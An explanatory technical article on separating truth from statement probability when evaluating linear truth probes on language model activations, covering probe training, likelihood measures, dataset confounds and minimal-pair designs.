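# Experimental designs that separate truth from probability in language model truth probes

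## Why true statements are usually also the probable ones

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the statement the model has just read is true. Researchers are interested in these probes because they are sometimes more accurate than the model's own output. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the two on the open model GPT-J in *Cognitive Dissonance*. On a set of crowdsourced factual claims, the model was correct 50.4% of the time when asked directly, and a probe was correct 71.0% of the time. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was less than one percentage point.

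A probe that detected truth could flag falsehoods in a model's output. But language models usually assign higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, so an accurate probe may be detecting probability instead. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists among its limitations that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, even though they generalise well to other datasets.

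### Next-token prediction and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model so that the tokens that actually follow, across a huge body of text, get higher probabilities. The probability of a whole statement is the product of these next-token probabilities. Since that product is tiny, researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability:

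$$\log p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

To make each prediction, the model passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. This vector is called the activation, or hidden state. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. To probe a statement, a researcher runs the model on it and saves the vector from a chosen layer and token.

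Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose which activations to probe by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2 models the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those the model had computed for Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Some of the activations that affected the answer were at the city's name and at the position where the model gives its answer, as one would expect. The others were at the end of the statement and its closing full stop, and Marks and Tegmark used this second group as their probe inputs.

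### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a weight and adds up the results to get a score $\boldsymbol{\theta}^T\mathbf{x}$. The weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a statement's activation lies along it. Training fits $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ to statements with known labels.

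Logistic regression turns the score into a probability of truth, $p = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}^T\mathbf{x} + b)$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It then searches for the weights and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A mass-mean probe needs no search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\boldsymbol{\mu}^+$, and subtracts the average of the false ones:

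$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_{\mathrm{mm}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-, \qquad p_{\mathrm{mm}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}_{\mathrm{mm}}^T\mathbf{x})$$

When the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected form, $\sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}_{\mathrm{mm}}^T\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{x})$, where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. They argue that if another feature varies independently of truth, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature, whereas averaging within each class cancels the feature out. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, also prefer class means,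 because tuned probes transferred worse between answer formats.

Researchers always test probes on statements left out of training, but they differ in how they choose those statements. Marks and Tegmark train on 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%, or on a different dataset. Jang and colleagues split their questions into five groups and keep every wording of a question in the same group, so that no question appears in both the training and test data. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, hold out a whole topic. These precautions stop a probe from passing the test by memorising content, but they don't separate truth from probability. If true statements are the probable ones in both the training topics and the test topic, a probe that detects probability will transfer just as well.

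The simplest measure of success is accuracy, but accuracy depends on the cutoff between "true" and "false". When Azaria and Mitchell applied a probe to sentences that a model had written itself, one version labelled 64% of them correctly with the standard cutoff and 71% with a cutoff tuned on separate examples. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the share of all pairs of one true and one false item in which the true item has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false items above true ones. Reversing the sign of the scores changes an AUROC of $a$ to $1-a$, so a probe at 0.1 separates the classes well but ranks them in the wrong order.

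### Where the overlap comes from

Truth and probability overlap partly because of the text that models learn from. People write that Paris is in France far more often than they write that it is in Peru. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) reproduces this pattern in a toy setting where every subject has one correct attribute. The correct attribute appears with probability $\rho$; otherwise, an attribute is drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{A}$. A model that has learned these frequencies, and has no other information about the text at hand, gives the correct attribute a probability of $\rho + (1-\rho)/|\mathcal{A}|$ and each wrong one $(1-\rho)/|\mathcal{A}|$. With $\rho = 0.8$ and 20 attributes, these probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01.

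A one-layer model trained on such data develops a linear direction that separates true from false sequences by contrasting the attribute the model predicted with the one that appeared. In this toy setting, "true" means "frequent for this subject", so the direction reflects whether the attribute matches the model's expectation, which makes truth hard to distinguish from probability. Real models may do something more sophisticated, but a linear direction that separates true from false statements is not enough to show that they do.

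Frequency in the training text may not be the only reason that true statements are usually more probable. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments in which each problem occurs twice in the training text, once with the right answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would split its probability evenly. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59.0% on the correct answer, while models of 3.5 to 26 million parameters stayed at chance. The proposed reason is that random errors are harder to encode than a rule that works. When the errors followed a learnable pattern, the advantage reversed in larger models, from 5 points above an even split to 7 below it.

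Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that developers train chat models to be honest after pretraining, which makes honest and true answers even more probable.

The rest of the correlation between truth and probability comes from how people build the datasets. Azaria and Mitchell's True-False dataset, which much later work reuses, has 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built the sentences for the first five topics from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true sentence that its atomic number is 1. To make a false sentence, they took the value from another row at random, such as 34 for hydrogen. For scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true statements and their opposites, and two people checked them. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were small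 nonlinear neural networks, averaged 71% accuracy on held-out topics for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B.

Random substitution produces some very odd sentences, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) cites this example, objects that the procedure pays little regard to plausibility, and instead chooses replacements by perplexity. Nobody would write the zebra sentence by mistake, so a model can assign it a low probability without any notion of truth. Marks and Tegmark's datasets have the same weakness, although they were built with more care. For statements about city locations, Marks and Tegmark drew each false country in proportion to how often it appears in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China", for example, are not disproportionately true. This balances the last word but doesn't change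 how well the country fits the city, and "The city of Baghdad is in China" is improbable because the two don't fit.

### How strong the overlap is

Marks and Tegmark measured it. In their affirmative statements about cities, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is $r = .85$. In their Spanish-English translations, where half the words carry a random wrong meaning, it is $r = .95$. (Insert "not" and the correlation turns negative.)

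These are very high values for a correlation with a yes-or-no label. Suppose that the two classes are equally large and that log-probability is normally distributed with the same spread in each. Then $r = .85$ puts the class averages 3.2 standard deviations apart, and a log-probability cutoff halfway between them would label about 95% of the statements correctly without using any activations. At $r = .95$ the distance is 6.1 standard deviations, and the cutoff would almost never mislabel a statement. High probe accuracy on such a dataset is therefore very little evidence about which of the two properties the probe detects.

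Truth and probability are less closely linked in other datasets. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, scored a multilingual version of the True-False statements with recent models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Log-likelihood alone ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of about .72 in English, but only .55 in Hindi, barely better than chance. Because the overlap depends on the dataset and the model, researchers need to measure it for each probe result they report.

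Azaria and Mitchell answered this objection with a few hand-picked sentences. OPT-6.7B gives "Humans don't need water" a far higher probability than a longer, true sentence about water, yet their probe scores both correctly. They concluded that the model's representation of accuracy differs a great deal from sentence probability. The examples show that the probe isn't reading the raw probability of the whole sentence, which falls with every added word. But its scores could still depend on something related, such as how expected the words are for a sentence of that kind. One example even suggests this. Azaria and Mitchell count "Kevin Durant is basketeer" as true, but it contains a very rare word, and the probe gave it a score of 0.05 out of 1.

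### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $L$ be its likelihood on the same scale, $+1$ for probable and $-1$ for improbable. Suppose the activation carries both, along directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\mathbf{x} = y\,\mathbf{u} + L\,\mathbf{v} + \text{other features}$$

If we ignore the other features, a probe with weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ gives the score $ay + bL$, where $a = \boldsymbol{\theta}^T\mathbf{u}$ and $b = \boldsymbol{\theta}^T\mathbf{v}$. If $L = y$ for every training statement, the score is $(a+b)\,y$, and the fit depends only on the sum $a+b$. A pure truth probe ($a=1$, $b=0$) then fits exactly as well as a pure likelihood probe ($a=0$, $b=1$), an even mixture of the two, or a probe with $a=2$ and $b=-1$, which counts likelihood against a statement. Adding more statements with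 $L = y$ does not help distinguish these probes, because that requires statements with $L \neq y$.

Four statements can show this. The first three are training data, and the fourth is used only for testing. The values of $L$ are illustrative.

| Statement | $y$ | $L$ | Truth probe ($a=1$, $b=0$) | Likelihood probe ($a=0$, $b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic number of hydrogen is 1. | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
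| The atomic number of hydrogen is 34. | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The zebra uses flying for locomotion. | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The Earth is flat. | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

With a cutoff at zero, both probes classify all the training data correctly. But they give opposite results for "The Earth is flat", a false statement that people have written down many times.

An actual training method would return neither of these directions. In this example the mass-mean direction runs from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, so it weights truth and likelihood equally, and the flat Earth statement lands exactly on the cutoff. If the model encodes likelihood three times as strongly as truth, the class means move to $(-1,-3)$ and $(1,3)$ and the mass-mean weights become $(2,6)$. The flat Earth statement, now at $(-1,3)$, then scores $-2+18 = 16$ and is classified as true. Logistic regression has the same problem, because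 on separable data like these it converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whose weights here point in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark's argument for class means assumed a nuisance feature that varies independently of truth, but likelihood varies with truth, so averaging doesn't remove it.

In real data, $L$ and $y$ only nearly coincide, and the exceptions pull the fit in one direction or the other. But strongly correlated sets contain few exceptions, and a probe with thousands of weights can often fit them using features unrelated to either property.

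In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses "perfect aliasing" for the extreme case in which two labels agree on all the training data, and demonstrates it with truth and the prescribed answer rather than truth and probability. In the demonstration, a model sees a secret bit and must report it honestly to an ally but report the opposite to an opponent. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on those trials are the same probe. On opponent trials, the labels are opposites, so that probe's AUROCs for the two labels must sum to one.

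This ambiguity affects probes in practice. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under that prompt with a probe carried over from another prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same opponent trials, one ranked the true bit with an AUROC of 0.080 and the other with 0.986. The result shows the same pattern as the toy table, but in real activations and with obedience in place of likelihood.

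Being able to decode a label does not show which variable a readout uses. This point is older than truth probes, and *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) makes it when reviewing earlier work. Even if likelihood were ruled out, truth would not be the only remaining candidate. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

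### Three ways to separate truth from likelihood

Researchers can separate truth from likelihood by choosing statements for which the two are unrelated or opposed. If true and false statements are equally probable, a likelihood probe should score at chance, and an AUROC clearly above 0.5 must come from something else. The test is sharper if the true statements are the improbable ones, because a truth probe should then score above 0.5 and a likelihood probe below it. Researchers can also add such statements to the training data, which a pure likelihood probe would then fit badly. The choice of training data may matter more than the choice of classifier. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes, all of them linear, and describe the make-up of the training data as the biggest difference between them. However, improbable truths may also be obscure or have unusual grammar, and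 the probe may respond to those properties instead.

Researchers can change the context by putting different text before the same question and candidate answers. Von Klinski and colleagues show the model questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes the false answer to the next question the likely one. In principle this is the cleanest comparison, because the same answer can be probable in one context and improbable in another, so its wording can't explain a change in the score. But changing the context affects more than probabilities. Jang and colleagues trained a readout on prompts asking whether a proposed answer is correct, then tested it on prompts asking whether the answer is incorrect. The AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650, and removing directions tied to how the model must phrase its reply brought it back to 0.802. A probe that fails in an altered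 context may have been tracking likelihood, or the new instructions may have disrupted it.

Researchers can adjust for probability statistically, without adding new statements. They fit a regression that predicts the probe's score from log-probability, subtract the predicted part, and test whether the remainder still separates true from false. If it does, and the regression has the right form, the score carries information about truth beyond the measured likelihood. The test can detect less when truth and log-probability are more strongly correlated. At $r = .95$, log-probability accounts for 90% of the variance in the truth labels. In a regression of the probe's score on both truth and log-probability, the standard error on truth is then about 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation; at $r = .85$, it is 1.9 times as large. A null result on such data is therefore weak evidence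 against the probe, because subtracting the predicted part also removes most of the truth signal.

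## Ways of measuring how probable a statement is

All of these methods need a measure of how probable a statement is, and researchers compute it in several ways. The choice matters because researchers can only balance the quantity they measure. For example, two sets of statements can have equal perplexity but differ in the probability of the words that make them true or false, and a probe could use that difference.

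### Three measures

The summed log-probability, whose formula appears above, covers the whole statement. The conditional log-probability covers only the deciding word, meaning the word that settles whether the statement is true. If that word consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and follows the text $c$, then

$$\log p(w \mid c) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(w_j \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

Many papers reverse the sign and call the result surprisal. Perplexity takes the average over all $n$ tokens of the statement and then undoes the logarithm:

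$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the tokens were, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely options.

Suppose that a model assigns the following probabilities to two statements (the numbers are invented):

- Whales (0.001) are (0.3) fish (0.02) . (0.5)
- Whales (0.001) are (0.3) mammals (0.2) that (0.2) live (0.3) in (0.8) the (0.7) sea (0.3) . (0.6)

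| Measure | "Whales are fish." | "Whales are mammals that live in the sea." | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −12.7 | −14.8 | False statement |
| Log-probability of "fish" or "mammals" | −3.9 | −1.6 | True statement |
| Perplexity | 24.0 | 5.2 | True statement |

The false statement is about eight times as probable as the true one by the summed measure, only because it is shorter. If two statements differ only in their last token, the three measures always agree.

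### What shifts each measure

Unlike the summed log-probability, perplexity corrects for length, but it falls whenever a statement gains tokens that are easier to predict than its average token. This makes it sensitive to how the model splits words. For example, a sentence about the city of Osh could end in either "Kyrgyzstan" (true) or "China" (false), with the other seven tokens having a total log-probability of −20. If "China" is one token with probability 0.3, the perplexity is 14.2. If "Kyrgyzstan" is three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.99 and 0.99, the perplexity is 8.7, even though the whole word is less probable than "China".

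Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a statement, which dilutes the effect of the word that makes it true or false. In a statement of 20 tokens, making one word ten times less probable raises the perplexity by only 12%. A researcher who matches the perplexity of true and false statements to within 12% could therefore miss a tenfold difference in the probability of the deciding word.

For short, uniform statements, it may not matter much whether the whole statement is scored by log-likelihood or perplexity. Srey and colleagues scored the multilingual True-False statements with both, and each measure had a mean AUROC of .644 over eight languages.

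The word "not" is usually improbable where it appears, so it tends to lower the total probability of a negated statement. When both statements in a pair contain "not" after the same opening, this reduction cancels out, but "not" can still affect the probability of the word that makes the statement true or false. Suppose that after "Paris is not in" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.3 and "Peru" 0.002, because France is still the country associated with Paris. The false statement is then 150 times as probable as the true one. This kind of effect would explain why Marks and Tegmark found a negative correlation between truth and log-probability in negated statements.

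Synonyms divide probability among themselves. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC": if either would be a correct answer, each takes probability from the other, and a wrong answer with only one name can come out ahead. Even spelling variants compete. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, keeps formatting and leading spaces consistent for this reason. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as

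$$\mathrm{SFC}(\mathcal{L}, x) = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \left( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of listed answers to the question $x$ and $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ contains the answer $\ell$ and all its synonyms. Competition can't change which answer wins if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. With answers at 0.60 and 0.10, at most 0.30 is left over and the ranking is safe. With answers at 0.30 and 0.20, up to 0.50 is left over and the ranking could reverse. Holtzman and colleagues' correction reweights each answer by how probable it is in that kind of task before the model sees the particular question.

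The text before a statement also changes its probability, and the size of the effect depends on whether the researcher measures a single word or the whole sentence. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested 100 items, including a sentence about a girl who "had a little beak and a bright yellow tail". This makes sense if the previous sentence describes her canary costume, but not if it only calls her a cute child. Across six models, the key word ("beak" in this example) was more probable after the helpful context in 90–99% of items, while the whole sentence was more probable in only 76–84%. Once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is easy to predict whatever came before.

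The probability of a statement also depends on which model assigns it. Kauf and colleagues also compared pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reverse. The base version of Mistral-7B gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability in 82% of pairs, and the version trained to follow instructions did so in 73%. To test whether a probe reads the model's own predictions, the scores should come from the probed model, with the same prompt format. Another model's scores are only a proxy, and a set of statements balanced on those scores may not be balanced for the probed model.

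### Model likelihood and human plausibility

Likelihood is also a common stand-in for plausibility, and it works fairly well for ordinary events. Kauf and colleagues took sentence pairs that people had rated from 1 to 7 and measured how often three 7-billion-parameter models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, gave the plausible sentence the higher summed log-probability. The rate was 93–97% when the implausible sentence was an impossible reversal, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", and 91–93% for pairs that contrasted an actor winning an award with an actor winning a battle. It was only 71–82% for pairs like the one about a nanny and a boy, where human ratings favored the intended sentence 95% of the time. Asking the models directly was less reliable, and two of the three model families performed at chance with every prompt.

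Frequency in text is an imperfect guide to plausibility because people tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out the obvious. Kauf and colleagues list this reporting bias among the things that confound log-probability, along with word frequency, length and tokenisation.

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) studied the low end of the probability scale. They wrote 70 event descriptions, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. For example, the endings for chilling a drink were ice, snow, fire and "yesterday". One group of 149 people sorted the events into the four categories, and another group of 50 rated their likelihood on a slider from 0 to 100. Hu and colleagues then computed the surprisal of each ending, averaged over its tokens, for five neural models from GPT-2 to Llama-3 70B and for a baseline that only counts word sequences.

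| Category | People who chose the intended category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

In all five neural models, mean surprisal rose from each category to the next, even after a regression adjusted for how often the endings occur in text. The counting baseline did not separate the four categories. So on average, the neural models distinguish improbable from impossible events. They also distinguish impossible from inconceivable events, which people rated as equally unlikely, so model likelihoods may differ even where human ratings match.

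The averages hide cases in which models usually give an impossible sentence a higher probability than a possible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested sentence pairs in which the impossible word is related to the context and the possible word is unusual. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from either a brake, which is impossible, or an explorer, which is odd but possible. Every base model tested gave the impossible sentence a higher probability in most of the 154 English pairs of this kind. Accuracy ranged from 16.8% for Gemma-2-9B to 42.6% for a small BLOOM model, where chance is 50%. The same models scored at least 95% when the possible sentence was typical and the impossible word was unrelated to the context.

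In the Pythia family, accuracy on the hard pairs never rose above chance during training at any size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the impossible sentences gave a living thing's role to an object, so results might differ for other kinds of impossibility. The result is still a reason not to treat log-probability as plausibility, since fitting the topic can make a word probable even when the sentence makes no sense.

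The activations seem to contain more information about plausibility than these probabilities do. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, averaged the differences between activations for pairs of sentences from different categories, which gives the same kind of direction as a mass-mean probe. They built the directions from the *Shades of Zero* items and tested them on three other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted sentences at least as well as summed log-probability did, including on pairs designed to mislead. They also fitted regressions to human judgements of whether an event is possible. Only 5% of people said that cleaning a cloud is possible. The regression on activation directions from Gemma-2-9B predicted 9%, and the one on log-probability predicted 57%.

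The comparison is somewhat uneven because the directions come from labelled examples, and the regression on them had three inputs while log-probability supplied only one. If the result holds, the model's activations represent plausibility, and true and false statements with equal log-probability may still differ in it. A probe could then pass a likelihood-matched test by detecting plausibility rather than truth.

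### Likelihood under "true" and "false"

Srey and colleagues use likelihoods in a different way, to estimate whether a claim is true. They put one of two preambles before the same claim $y$: "The following statement is factually true:" ($z_1$) or the same sentence with "false" ($z_0$). Their score, called Contrastive Factual Evidence, is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\hat{E}(y) = \log q(y \mid z_1) - \log q(y \mid z_0)$$

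In practice they divide by the number of tokens and average over five wordings of the preambles. Anything that affects both likelihoods equally, such as a rare name or a long sentence, cancels out. Before the division by length, a claim with log-likelihoods of −30 and −31 gets the same score as one with −60 and −61, although the second claim is far less probable.

In English the contrastive score reached an AUROC of .778, compared with .725 for plain log-likelihood, and its mean over eight languages was .689. Most of the gain came from the subtraction, since the likelihood after the "true" preamble reached .631 alone and the likelihood after the "false" preamble .603. Length normalisation made almost no difference. A normalised version of asking the model whether the claim is true did about as well, at .694.

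Whether this still counts as mere probability depends on what "mere" excludes. Nothing goes into the score except next-token probabilities. But Bayes' rule gives it another reading:

$$\hat{E}(y) = \log \frac{q(z_1 \mid y)}{q(z_0 \mid y)} - \log \frac{q(z_1)}{q(z_0)}$$

On this interpretation, the score measures how much the claim shifts the odds towards the "true" preamble. That is closer to a truth judgement than to a measure of how expected the text is, so a probe's correlation with the score doesn't show that the probe detects likelihood in the sense that worries critics.

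The score could still carry some ordinary likelihood. Srey and colleagues plot each claim by its two log-likelihoods and point out that the direction of the difference is at right angles to the direction of the sum. Right angles in the plot do not make the two quantities uncorrelated across claims, though. Their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\log q_1 - \log q_0,\ \log q_1 + \log q_0) = \mathrm{Var}(\log q_1) - \mathrm{Var}(\log q_0),$$

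where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the likelihoods after the two preambles. This is zero only if both vary equally. An odd claim might, for instance, lose less probability after the "false" preamble simply because odd claims are what people expect there. The True-False statements can't rule this out, since their true and false versions differ in plain likelihood as well. A likelihood-matched set would be a better test.

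### Which measure suits which design

| Design | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-word minimal pairs | Log-probability of the deciding word, summed over its tokens | The opening is the same, so only this word and what follows can differ |
| Negated statements | Summed log-probability, reported separately for affirmative and negated statements | "Not" lowers the total whether or not the statement is true |
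| Likelihood-matched sets | Perplexity, with a check on the deciding word | Perplexity handles unequal lengths but dilutes the deciding word |
| Plausible falsehoods and improbable truths | Human ratings alongside model likelihood | A word can be probable because it fits the topic, even in an impossible sentence |
| Altered contexts | Log-probability of each candidate answer given the full prompt | Whole-sentence scores recover after an unexpected word |
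| Statistical removal | Several likelihood measures from the probed model, entered together | Removing one measure leaves whatever the others capture |

The contrastive score is partly an estimate of truth, so it doesn't belong in that last regression if the aim is to remove likelihood alone. Subtracting what it predicts would also remove some of the signal that a truth probe should have. It is more useful as a baseline, because a probe that beats it on a likelihood-matched set has found something that this way of reading the model's outputs misses.

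## Minimal pairs that differ in one word

"The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." differ only in their last word, which makes the first true and the second false. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, builds a truth probe from minimal pairs like this one. Vicidomini runs the model on each sentence separately and saves its activation at the closing full stop. Subtracting the false sentence's activation from the true one's removes whatever the two have in common, such as the topic. Vicidomini changes a content word instead of inserting "not" because "not" adds a signal of its own and shifts every later token by one position.

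Minimal pairs deal well with topic, length and grammar. They don't deal with probability, and in one respect they make that problem worse.

### What cancels and what remains

Let $c$ be the shared opening, $w^+$ the true word and $w^-$ the false one. The difference between the two statements' log-probabilities is

$$\log p(c\,w^+.) - \log p(c\,w^-.) = \log\frac{p(w^+ \mid c)}{p(w^- \mid c)} + \log\frac{p(\text{.} \mid c\,w^+)}{p(\text{.} \mid c\,w^-)}.$$

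The term $\log p(c)$ occurs in both totals and cancels, however rare the subject is. The totals therefore differ only by the gap at the changed word and any gap at the full stop. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Tokyo" 0.0005, and then gives the full stop 0.4 after "Paris" and 0.3 after "Tokyo". The gap in log probability is 7.1 at the word and 0.3 at the full stop. This makes the true statement 1,600 times as probable as the false one, so the pair isolates the difference in likelihood but doesn't remove it.

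Katz measures the surprisal of "Paris" and "Tokyo" in this pair as an indirect test of what the model has learned, with the caveat that "Paris" may simply end such sentences more often in the training data. This is the central problem for a truth probe, which could separate the two sentences by their probability rather than their truth.

Pairing can even make likelihood a better predictor of truth. Suppose that the log-probabilities of the openings have a standard deviation of 10 across a dataset, because some subjects are much rarer than others, and that the true word's log-probability is higher than the false word's by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If everything is independent and normally distributed, a random true statement has a higher total log-probability than a random false one about 64% of the time. Within a pair, the true statement has the higher total 98% of the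 time, because the openings no longer add noise. Fitting a probe direction to pair differences uses this less noisy signal.

If the changed word comes earlier in the sentence, every later token can add to the gap in probability. "Chicago is in Canada" and "Toronto is in Canada" differ first in how probable the city's name is and then in how probable "Canada" is after it. Vicidomini plans a future test with pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", where only the operator changes. Both end in "4", but the model presumably assigns it a much lower probability after "2 − 2 =".

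Equal length in words also doesn't guarantee equal length in tokens. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 queries about finance, medicine and transport, each with a correct and an incorrect answer meant to be one token long. Qwen2-1.5B's tokenizer split several answers into multiple tokens, so the activation came from the wrong position, and probe accuracy stayed at 0.50 in every layer. Marín considers this result a likely artefact and bases the conclusions on six other models.

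### Crossing the words

In a set of simple pairs, some words may occur mostly in true statements and others mostly in false ones. A probe could then learn which words to trust. Researchers can prevent this by swapping the words between two pairs:

| | ... is in France. | ... is in Japan. |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | true | false |
| **Tokyo** | false | true |

Each city and each country now occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one. A score that adds a number for the city to a number for the country therefore can't separate the true statements from the false ones. If "France" gets a higher number than "Japan", the true statement about Paris scores higher than the false one about Paris, but the true statement about Tokyo scores lower than the false one about Tokyo. The same holds for the two cities. Two of the four comparisons between a true and a false statement are always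 wrong, so the AUROC within the square is exactly 0.5.

Log-probability isn't such a score, because it also depends on how well the two words go together. Write it as

$$\log p(w \mid c) = \log p(w) + a(c, w),$$

where $a(c,w)$ is the amount by which the opening $c$ raises or lowers the word's log-probability. Adding up the two true statements and subtracting the two false ones gives

$$a(\text{Paris}, \text{France}) + a(\text{Tokyo}, \text{Japan}) - a(\text{Paris}, \text{Japan}) - a(\text{Tokyo}, \text{France}).$$

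The base frequencies of "France" and "Japan" have cancelled, but the associations have not. They all favour the true statements.

For the same reason, truth and log-probability still had a correlation of .85 in Marks and Tegmark's city statements, even though they had balanced the countries. They suggest that models at an intermediate stage may represent "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, instead of truth. A crossed set can't separate truth from close association in affirmative statements.

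*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses word swaps on a much larger scale, with facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each subject has one true statement and one false one, and the false object is always another subject's true object in the same relation. For someone who served in the United States Army, for instance, the false object might be the Marine Corps. One handwritten template per relation produces both statements, so no model writes or labels them.

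The procedure needs relations in which each subject has only one correct object, because otherwise the statement might still be true after the swap. It kept 37 of the 38 relations that came close to this and dropped one in which only 758 of 1,657 subjects could receive a false object. It also drops facts in which the subject and object share a word, since a probe could match the words without using any information about the fact. Finally, it samples subjects across ten levels of fame so that well-known names don't dominate the dataset.

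These checks rule out several shortcuts, but the true object is still usually the one the model associates with the subject. Servedio and colleagues target this difference in association directly by using perplexity to choose the false word.

### The shared full stop

When the changed word comes last, an activation taken at that word encodes the word itself. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations taken at the last word, the main directions of variation sometimes grouped statements by country, with a cluster for sentences ending in "China" whether they were true or false. If the activation is taken at the full stop instead, the token is the same for every statement.

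Vicidomini measured how much this matters by running the experiment with and without the full stop. The embedding layer is a useful check because each token there has only its entry in a lookup table, with no information from other tokens. With a shared full stop, the true and false sentences have identical vectors at this layer, so the AUROC must be 0.500. Without it, the AUROC averaged 0.534 over six models, with a range from 0.480 to 0.549.

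That increase is small. Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single AUROC at about 0.022 for 250 pairs, and averaging over models doesn't reduce the error much if all the models are tested on the same pairs. The effect on the later layers is more convincing. Vicidomini compares a probe restricted to one direction with a full linear probe that can use the whole activation. The full probe's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it, and in one model the advantage without it was exactly zero.

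Vicidomini attributes the result from the version without a full stop to the identity of the last word. Someone who had run only that version would have concluded that truth occupies a single direction in every model. The axes from the two versions are also about 62 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.474).

Marín's probes read the activation at the answer token itself, so they lack this control. Their peak accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 in the six usable models. Accuracy at the embedding layer was at chance, which suggests that the probes couldn't identify correct answers from the answer words alone. Marín also states that the matched pairs isolate correctness from token frequency, but the design doesn't ensure this because it doesn't match the two answers for frequency.

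Marín lists two relevant missing controls. One is a run with an unrelated word of matched frequency, which would show whether the activations respond to a factual error or to any forced word. The other is a measurement of how strongly the model prefers the correct answer before either answer appears, which would approximate the likelihood gap.

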